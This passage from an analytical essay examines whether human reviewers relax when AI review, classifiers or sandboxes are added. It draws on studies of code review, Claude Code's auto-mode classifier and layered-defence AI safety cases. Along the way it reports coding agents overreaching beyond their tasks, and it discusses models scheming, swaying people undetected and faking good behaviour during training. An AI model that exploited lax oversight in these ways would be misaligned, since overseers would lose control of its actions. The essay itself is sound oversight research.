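This doesn't conflict with the rise in comments that Xu and colleagues found. They compared adopters with non-adopters in the same months, so any decline common to both groups cancels out. Reviewers everywhere could have been commenting less on each change, while adopters' comments fell more slowly or Copilot's comments made up the difference.

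### Who was there to review

The share of changes that received any human review is a cruder measure than comments, but size distorts it less. Across all the merged changes that Bodkin and colleagues studied, this share fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Nearly all of the drop came from high-volume accounts. Among ordinary accounts, the share was 78% in early 2024, about 82% in October 2025 and 77% in June 2026, when 22% of their merged changes showed signs of AI.

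Much of the drop among high-volume accounts may have little to do with how careful people are. In projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of those accounts' changes in June 2026, compared with about 13% in other projects. One person may be running some of the others with the help of agents, in which case there was never a colleague to review the changes.

Small projects may also explain why people seem to review AI-written changes less often. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI than for those without. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors, which suggests that the unreviewed AI-written changes were concentrated in projects with few people.

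*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Of 33,596 AI-written changes, 61% had no review by a person or a machine. But in projects where the study had both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes, so even human comments can overstate how much people checked.

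Developers can also become more careful over time, as they seem to have done with code written by AI agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged changes written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual rate for human-written changes.

The results depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent group of human-written changes. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Either classification is reasonable, because the developer requested the code but didn't write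 it, and may also have approved some of the agent's individual commands.

All three studies group code changes by who wrote them, not by whether a human reviewer expected an AI tool to check them too. They can show how human review changes as AI writes more code, but they can't separate the effect of AI review from that of having more code to read.

### What reviewers say about authors and themselves

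For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. AI review was almost universal at the company, and 93% of respondents had seen an AI reviewer comment on a change they were reviewing. Respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now.

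| | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The reviewer found problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |

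Some interviewees described authors taking less care because they expected later checks. One said that people submit whatever the agent wrote and expect "other people to be the checks and balances". But the survey found no significant change on the two questions closest to whether authors check their own work, which covered problems they should have caught and evidence of testing. There is clearer evidence of authors being unable to explain their code, but that could happen simply because an AI wrote it, even if no AI reviewed it.

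The researchers chose most interviewees for their heavy reviewing loads, so the interviewees' experiences may have been worse than usual. The survey sampled people more broadly, but only 9% of those invited gave usable answers.

The evidence that reviewers are taking less care is stronger, though it is self-reported. About a third said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. They also reported larger code changes and difficulty keeping up with the volume, so a lack of time is enough to explain much of this. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, a longer queue also reduces care, even when nobody trusts a machine too much.

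Trust in AI also seems to contribute. Of those asked about AI review, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Many reviewers evidently rely on a tool they know is incomplete. Their worry doesn't show that they missed defects, however, and 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse.

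Both could be true if reviewers have moved their effort elsewhere. Most respondents (71%) said they now concentrate more on a change's purpose and design. One interviewee welcomed software taking over low-level review because it left room for "much richer higher-level review". This resembles the skill reallocation that van de Sande and colleagues proposed for endoscopists. It is a good use of time where the AI catches ordinary coding errors, but when the AI misses one, there may be no one reading closely enough to catch it.

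People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt it. Heavy workloads may also have led the maintainers who adopted Copilot to do so.

Reviewers may also relax because AI-written code looks good. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory of how its parts affect one another. They offer the theory as hypotheses to test, since it describes what practitioners believe. In it, a heavy load makes reviewers skim, and clean, professional-looking code makes them less vigilant. Distrust of AI counteracts both effects. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, even when the person who submitted it has a good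 record.

Human reviewers can also push work back to authors. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written changes. Respondents were willing to review a change if the author explained why it was needed, kept it to a manageable size, showed how they had tested it and stayed available to answer for it. Otherwise, they were more likely to postpone or reject it. An author who expects this has a reason to be careful about a fault even if it would never cause harm. In the model of a reviewer who chooses how hard to look, a penalty for faults the reviewer personally missed had the same effect.

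An AI reviewer that only comments gives authors a weaker reason to take less care. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 45% of respondents said that at least half the time, authors did not engage with AI comments. Some of those authors may never have looked at the comments, and those who didn't were probably not counting on the tool to catch their mistakes.

### When an AI's approval counts

Until recently, Copilot could only comment, and its reviews did not count towards the approvals a project requires before merging. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) says that administrators can now let Copilot submit approvals that do count. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to particular files. Like a person's approval, Copilot's lapses if the author adds new code afterwards.

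In a project that requires one approval, Copilot's approval could replace a human reviewer's. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. A person might then only ask for the change and, if the project still requires a person to do so, merge it.

The data from Xu, Bodkin, Newman and their colleagues all predate this feature, so they can't show how it affects authors or reviewers. The feature could give authors more reason to write changes that pass the tool's review and less reason to make them easy for a colleague to follow. If a project requires two approvals and Copilot gives one, the remaining reviewer may feel less responsible, or may feel more responsible as the only human reviewer.

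Replacing the human reviewer with Copilot could let more faulty changes through than a less careful reviewer would. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 faulty changes reach review, and Copilot and a careful reviewer each miss 40, independently of each other. Then 16 get past both. If the reviewer relaxes and misses 70, 28 get past both. If Copilot's approval replaces the reviewer's, all 40 that Copilot misses get through.

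## People approving the actions of coding agents

Code review begins once a change is ready, but a coding agent runs commands on the programmer's computer while it is still working. Some of these commands can do immediate harm, such as deleting files or uploading a password. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked the user before taking most such actions. The user read the command in a permission prompt and approved or rejected it.

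Anthropic replaced the human check with an automated one, rather than keeping these prompts and adding a filter behind them, as the accounts office did with its payment program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on three of its paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another setting. In auto mode, a second language model, called a classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes the classifier as reviewing actions "instead of you".

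### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode. File searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier that decides whether to block an action, but most other actions go through it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, in which the model reasons before deciding.

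The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR", for example, hadn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so attentive ones should be good at catching such mistakes. That is a reason to expect a person and the classifier to miss different things.

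### One dangerous command in a long session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They took part in a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it caused no harm. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

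The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The rest of this table is a calculation from those counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, so their failures were positively correlated. If the failures had been independent, both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110. If every tester saw a different command, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 studies. But the article doesn't give the number of different commands. If many testers saw the same few, one or two commands that were hard for both testers and the classifier could explain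 much of the correlation.

The testers caught so few commands that the joint miss rate had to be close to the classifier's own 11.0%, however strongly the failures were correlated. The actual joint rate was 10.4%. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts 9.5%, which is fairly close, but the match is weak evidence that multiplication is a reliable way to estimate the joint rate. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

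Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but part of it may reflect who was answering the late prompts, since testers who approved everything without reading may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the start.

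The late figure may be even worse than it looks. Claude Code users reject about 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, their 5% block rate on dangerous ones means they could hardly tell the two apart. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

None of this measures whether people take less care because they expect a later check. Anthropic did not present the prompts as backed by a classifier, so the weak human check reflects habit and fatigue rather than reliance on one. The test setting may have had an effect similar to that of a later check, since testers may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. They were also not protecting their own code, and people working on a live system might do better. Anthropic was also evaluating a product that it sells.

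The study also gave people little chance to use their main advantage over the classifier, which is knowing what the user wanted. The commands were so clearly dangerous that people could catch them without that knowledge. A better test of whether the two checks complement each other would use commands that are harmful only because the user didn't ask for them.

### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking through by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence of that, because most commands are safe. OpenAI made a similar change to its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than people's even though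 it doesn't get tired. The tester study is much better evidence of carelessness because every command in it should have been refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. These rates don't directly compare care, since someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But they do show that users don't approve whatever an agent proposes. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something the user has an opinion about.

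Command prompts can also be hard to judge, even when someone reads them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

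Many users had already stopped checking the agent's actions. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. For those users, auto mode adds a check where there was none. It also sets aside the broadest rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

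In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

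### Replacing the human check or keeping it

The tester counts can also show what other arrangements would have achieved. These figures assume that people would judge each command exactly as the testers did:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person decides alone | 13.6% |
| Classifier decides alone | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 89.6% |
| Classifier flags, person makes the final decision | 13.0% |

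The last arrangement does worst because it stops a command only if the classifier flags it and the person then refuses. Real users would presumably pay more attention to a flagged command than the testers paid to an unmarked one. They would also see fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that every unnecessary request uses up attention the user will need for a dangerous one, so a guard that prompts the user five times may be safer than one that does so three hundred times.

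An experiment with a much shorter session found no such benefit. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One, for example, publicly announced that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model cleared eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. This group allowed 46.1% of the seven, a difference that chance could easily explain.

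Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute Turan's argument. It does show that people with the final say can undo much of what the model catches. The model held back every overreaching action, and people released nearly half of them, just as the prescribing students sometimes dismissed correct alerts. Blocking those ten actions outright would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the task required.

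Yan also tested a group who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each category, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. That rate overstates how permissive the group was, because it leaves out the categories people had forbidden. About 60% of all overreaching actions still went ahead, compared with 40% among people asked about everything. The group felt no less in control than the others. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, which would resemble relaxation, but we can't tell from the experiment why they approved more.

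Claude Code's auto mode still leaves some decisions to the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but it may ask the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants one of these must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

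Codex works much the same way. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do only limited damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent rejected seven, and Codex found another way in four of those cases, so the user had to deal with only three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

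Whether to keep a human check in front of the classifier depends mostly on how good that check is. A careful reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that the classifier misses would cut the joint miss rate from 11.0% to 4.4%, and would be well worth having. If knowing about the classifier led that reviewer to stop looking, the joint miss rate would go back up by 6.6 percentage points, compared with a rise of only 0.6 points if the testers had stopped looking.

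Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and still advises users to personally check major changes to live systems. Users who do this in auto mode will know that a classifier is also checking. Their care matters most, but the tester study has no information about them.

Results from real use favour the classifier, but less clearly than the tester study does. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless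 sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

### Less care when something else limits the damage

The closest evidence that people supervising agents become less careful concerns sandboxes. Like a downstream filter, a sandbox reduces the harm from a wrong approval, though it doesn't judge whether a command is right. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. That is reasonable, given the reduced harm. Three of the 18 interviewees went further and said they paid less attention when working in a controlled environment.

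Paying less attention is still risky with the sandbox, because an agent can do unwanted things inside it. One of those three gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well.

Automated tests can also give people a reason to stop checking the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants saw the results before handing in their work, so relying on a pass is automation bias, not relaxation in the strict sense.

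Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they failed to fix it, they usually rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant said they "assumed the solution was correct" when the tests and the automated check both passed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some further checking after the check passed, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. As in Cymek's robot experiment, a record of participants' activity would have made their checking look better than it was.

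Seeing an automated check fail may restore people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one in which the automated checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

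## What relaxation does to layered-defence arguments in AI safety cases

Companies that release AI models usually rely on several safeguards at once, and some explain in writing why they think the combination is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has that ability and argues that safeguards will prevent the harm.

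Control cases often depend on layered defence, the use of several safeguards so that a failure of one need not cause harm. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it, and they illustrate its attraction with an example. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

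### How one published case counts its layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. One classifier screens each request, and another screens the reply. Users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, and identity checks make new accounts hard to get. A person reviews only the most serious incidents and can report the user to the authorities.

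The company pays a red team to get harmful answers out of the assistant with the refusals and both classifiers running, and records how long this takes, rather than giving each layer a miss rate and multiplying. Because this tests the layers together, the result already includes the effect of any tendency to fail on the same requests. Actual bans would keep interrupting the red team, so a second team measures how long a banned user needs to get a new account, and the company adds that time for every ban the first team would have received.

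In an invented example, a novice needs 200 answers and can use ten a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. Getting past the refusals and classifiers adds 30 days, and five bans add two days each. With safeguards, the novice therefore needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success as after 20 days without them. The last step is to estimate how many novices would persist that long.

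Adding two days for each ban treats the bans as independent. It assumes that the fifth new account takes as much effort as the first, but an attacker who buys five accounts at once spends far less effort on each. Clymer and colleagues have experts allow for illegal methods that the second team can't try, and that allowance may cover bulk buying.

The case also relies on staff responding quickly, which nobody measures. The company promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards its limit. In one simulation, a trick that defeats every safeguard becomes public, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a month looks fast enough. But the only evidence that staff would respond within a month is the company's own policy. Staff who trust the classifiers might be slow to believe that the classifiers had failed. Clymer and colleagues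 suggest practice drills, which would test how quickly staff respond.

The safety calculation counts only the attacker's time, so it leaves out any protection from the person who reviews serious incidents. This choice is cautious, and it means the risk estimate is no less valid if that reviewer relaxes.

### Human oversight as an unstated layer

Human checking can also support an inability case. DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their employers, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human. DeepMind tested Gemini's stealth and concluded that the model fell short.

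If staff check a model's work less closely than a colleague's, the model needs less stealth to avoid detection than DeepMind assumed, so its failure on stealth tests is less reassuring. DeepMind's safety case gives no estimate of how often oversight misses problems, so readers can't tell how much the conclusion depends on oversight.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged this reliance on oversight. Six reviewers had each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They found no description of who reviews the model's work, how quickly those people can intervene or how they would shut the model down. The reviewers also doubted that a company would supervise AI as closely as employees, because a model can produce more work than people can read, looser permissions save money, and trust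 tends to grow over time. They list automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure as predictable failures, and note that many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

The reviewers also questioned whether ordinary oversight works well enough for people. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The normal controls failed to stop the update, so nobody had to hide anything for it to get through.

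The reviewers made these arguments without measuring anyone's oversight. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release. DeepMind had listed several of the same weaknesses. Still, some of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues reported the kind of growing carelessness that worried the reviewers.

### Two faults in a multiplied figure

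Suppose a developer has an employee approve or reject each action that an AI agent proposes, and a filter then checks the approved ones, as in the accounts office. In last year's tests, the employee missed 10% of harmful actions. The filter misses 5%, so the developer multiplies the two rates and claims a joint miss rate of 0.5%.

The employee took that test before the filter existed. If an employee who knows about the filter misses 40%, the joint miss rate is 2%, four times the claimed rate.

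The other fault is correlated failure, which means that the checks fail on the same actions more often than independence predicts. Let h be the employee's miss rate, a the filter's, and r the correlation between their failures, which is zero when they are independent. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the exact joint rate for two layers:

joint miss rate = h·a + r·√(h(1−h)·a(1−a))

The first term is the product, and the second corrects it for correlation. When h is 40% and a is 5%, the product is 2% and the square root is about 0.107. A correlation of 0.2 therefore adds about 2.1 percentage points, for a total of about 4.1%.

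| | Joint miss rate | Share of the filter's misses that the employee catches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim (h = 10%, r = 0) | 0.5% | 90% |
| Correlation only (h = 10%, r = 0.2) | 1.8% | 64% |
| Relaxation only (h = 40%, r = 0) | 2.0% | 60% |
| Both (h = 40%, r = 0.2) | 4.1% | 17% |

Either fault alone raises the joint rate roughly fourfold, and the two together raise it eightfold. The developer was counting on employees to catch 90% of what the filter missed, but with both faults they catch only 17%. The filter alone would miss 5%, so the human check adds very little.

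A correlation of 0.2 is large for these miss rates, because r can't exceed 0.28. The maximum depends on h and a, so a low r doesn't by itself show that two layers are nearly independent. For instance, the counts from Anthropic's tester study give an r of about 0.09, where the maximum was 0.14.

Correlation can arise even if neither check influences the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) draws on older research into software reliability to explain that some problems are hard for every checker. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are blatant and 10% are disguised. The filter misses 1% of the blatant actions and 41% of the disguised ones, or 5% overall. Employees miss 34% of the blatant actions and 94% of the disguised ones, or 40% overall. Even if the checks are independent within each group, 4.2% of all harmful actions get past both, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. More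 than nine-tenths of the actions that get past both are disguised.

Measuring h again would therefore not be enough to correct the claim. An employee who approves two in every five actions without looking, and judges the rest perfectly, also misses 40% of harmful actions. But the joint rate is only 2%, because that employee misses blatant and disguised actions equally often. An employee with the same overall miss rate who glances at everything and catches mainly the blatant cases leaves about twice as many harmful actions undetected.

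### The better single layer as a safe bound

When a developer knows nothing about how the layers' failures are related, it can safely claim only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the better layer's. An action that gets past both checks must have got past the filter, so the joint rate can't exceed the filter's 5%, whatever the employee does. Eslamimehr proves the same bound for any number of layers. The joint rate reaches the bound if every problem that the best layer misses also gets past all the others.

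The bound avoids both faults. It doesn't assume independence, and when the filter is the better layer, the developer doesn't need to know how much employees have relaxed. In the example, the developer can safely claim 5%, which is ten times the original figure.

It also shows when adding a filter could backfire. If the filter alone misses a smaller share of problems than employees used to, the new joint miss rate can't be higher than the old human rate, even if employees stop looking altogether. Employees used to miss 10%, so a filter that misses 5% can't increase the share missed, but one that misses 20% could.

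The bound applies only if each layer can stop a problem by itself. A filter whose warnings people can dismiss, like the prescribing alerts, may let through a larger share of problems than its miss rate. The miss rate must also come from tests on problems like those the filter will meet in use. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, did worse on a small set of real overreaching actions than on planted commands, so a developer would need to justify using the lower miss rate from the planted commands.

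Eslamimehr also considers a single cause that disables every layer. Suppose a company's written policy omits one kind of harm. Its classifier and reviewers were both trained on that policy, so both miss that harm. If a shared cause like this affects a fraction γ of cases, and the layers are independent in the rest, the joint miss rate is at most γ plus (1−γ) times the product of the individual rates. With γ at 1%, the bound for the ten safeguards in the opening example is about 1% instead of one in ten billion. Correcting the policy would lower that bound much more than adding an eleventh safeguard.

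### Separate work with the same faults

The best-known test of independence involved computer programs. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of critical software separately, running them together and accepting the majority's answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

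The programs were very reliable individually, with 23 of them correct on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same tests. To determine whether three points lay on a straight line, some students checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. People can easily overlook the same case without copying each other.

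Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents with models from several companies and in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

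Redundancy nevertheless helped a great deal. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. Single programs averaged 387 failures, while groups of three averaged 131, about a third as many. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that groups would have averaged less than one failure if the programs had failed independently. The extra programs were therefore worth adding, but a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated failures by a factor of several hundred.

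Layers in sequence have an advantage over a vote because a problem gets through only if every layer fails, whereas two bad programs can outvote a good one. Knight and Leveson also cautioned that their result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work", only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

### Shared weaknesses in AI training methods

Dung and Mai assessed seven methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three methods that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings, another trains it on ratings from an AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable under the same five conditions,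 and the last two also share a sixth, collusion between AI systems.

A company that used all three would have much less protection than the number of methods suggests. But these are reasoned judgements from two researchers, who call them exploratory. We can't infer the value of r from a shared weakness, because the condition may be rare or one method may be less affected by it. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In its discussion, iterated amplification, one of the more expensive methods, may be prone to deception and collusion, but in its summary table the method is marked as safe from both.

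They advise valuing a safeguard partly for failing in different circumstances from the others. Suppose a company has a filter that misses 5% and can add one more layer. By the correlation formula, adding a second classifier that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between its misses and the filter's, would leave 3.8% missed by both. Adding a human check that misses 40%, but fails independently of the filter, would leave 2%, so the human check would be the better addition despite being less accurate on its own.

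Good design could even make r negative. Ghanem cites earlier theory showing that deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones, for example when a person concentrates on the cases the filter handles worst. Ghanem warns that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming their own is no longer independent of it.

### When more guards might mean less security

So far, adding a layer could at worst achieve nothing, provided the new layer was better than the old one. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, went further, arguing that extra protection can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. After the attacks of September 2001, experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire. A single failure, such as a guard secretly working for the attackers, could defeat the whole force. Guards might shirk because others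 were also on duty, and managers might overcompensate, taking more risks because they felt safer.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives examples of the first two. An accident on a DC-10 airliner destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three of the plane's supposedly redundant hydraulic lines. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, but gives no evidence of how carefully any of them checked.

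Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), showed that the effectiveness of the whole force depends heavily on that rule. Bunn tried lowering each guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value with each addition, so that it never reaches zero. The table gives the resulting effectiveness of the whole force, assuming that guards fail independently and attackers succeed only if every guard fails.

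| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Reduce by 15% each time | Reduce by 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% |

In the first column, security peaks at two guards and falls to zero at six. In the last column, it keeps improving until it is close to its maximum. Bunn thought the subtraction rule implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't expect everyone to stop working.

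Bunn agreed that guards affect one another, and added reasons for concern, such as overtime and hurried hiring. But more guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay, and would also allow rules requiring two people to be present, which make it harder for a single traitor to do damage. Bunn concluded that the argument called for careful thought about numbers but did not show that extra guards were useless. Sagan had acknowledged this limit.

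No public data showed how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks. But guards know when a mock attack is happening, so they probably shirk less during one. Participants in Cymek's experiments may also have shirked less because they were being observed.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three claims. Common failures made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the damage from common failures. Overcompensation did not make it backfire by itself, but left it more exposed to a common failure. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real security forces behave this way.

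Overcompensation matters for AI developers because a miss rate doesn't measure it. Suppose new safeguards cut the joint miss rate from 10% to 2%, and the developer responds by giving its agents access to more sensitive systems. If the agents then attempt ten times as many harmful actions, twice as many get through as before. Total harm could double while the developer accurately reports a lower miss rate.

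### Claims and evidence for a sound case

A developer who wants credit for a human check in front of a filter needs to support more than two separate miss rates.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each layer can stop a harmful action by itself | A description of who acts first, what each checker sees and who can override whom, with records of actual overrides |
| The human miss rate applies to the current system | Results from the staff who do the work, at their normal workload, after they have had time to get used to the filter |
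| The joint miss rate is as low as stated | Tests that put the same harmful cases through every layer, or else the better layer's rate alone |
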